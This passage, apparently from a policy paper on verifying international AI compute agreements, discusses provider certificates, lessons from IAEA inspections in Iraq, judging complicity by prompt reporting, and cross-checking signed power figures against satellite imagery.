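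Certificates from known sites would not reveal an undeclared one. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on routine inspections of particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to consider a much wider range of information about each country as a whole.

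Baker and colleagues suggest judging whether a provider or government was complicit in a customer's violation by whether it reported the violation promptly. Each should usually discover a violation on its own machines or territory before foreign inspectors do, so silence suggests it was involved, while a prompt report makes it more likely that the customer acted alone. A government could exploit this by reporting a small violation, blaming a private company and continuing a larger program elsewhere.

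Even at a site that inspectors already know about, a certificate can add information that other records lack. A chip register gives the owner and location of the hardware, an inspection can confirm the number of chips on one day, and a power meter shows how heavily the site is being used. None of these shows which customer rented, say, 20,000 of the chips from March to June. With a signed certificate naming the customer, the authority can ask that customer for its own records and check whether it also rented chips elsewhere.

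A false certificate can also give inspectors a specific claim to test. Suppose a state-controlled operator certifies that a hall used an average of 20 megawatts, but satellite images show it running enough cooling equipment for 60 megawatts. Other governments would have good grounds to demand an inspection, and the operator would have to explain the figure it had signed, although the images would not establish that anyone had trained a prohibited model.
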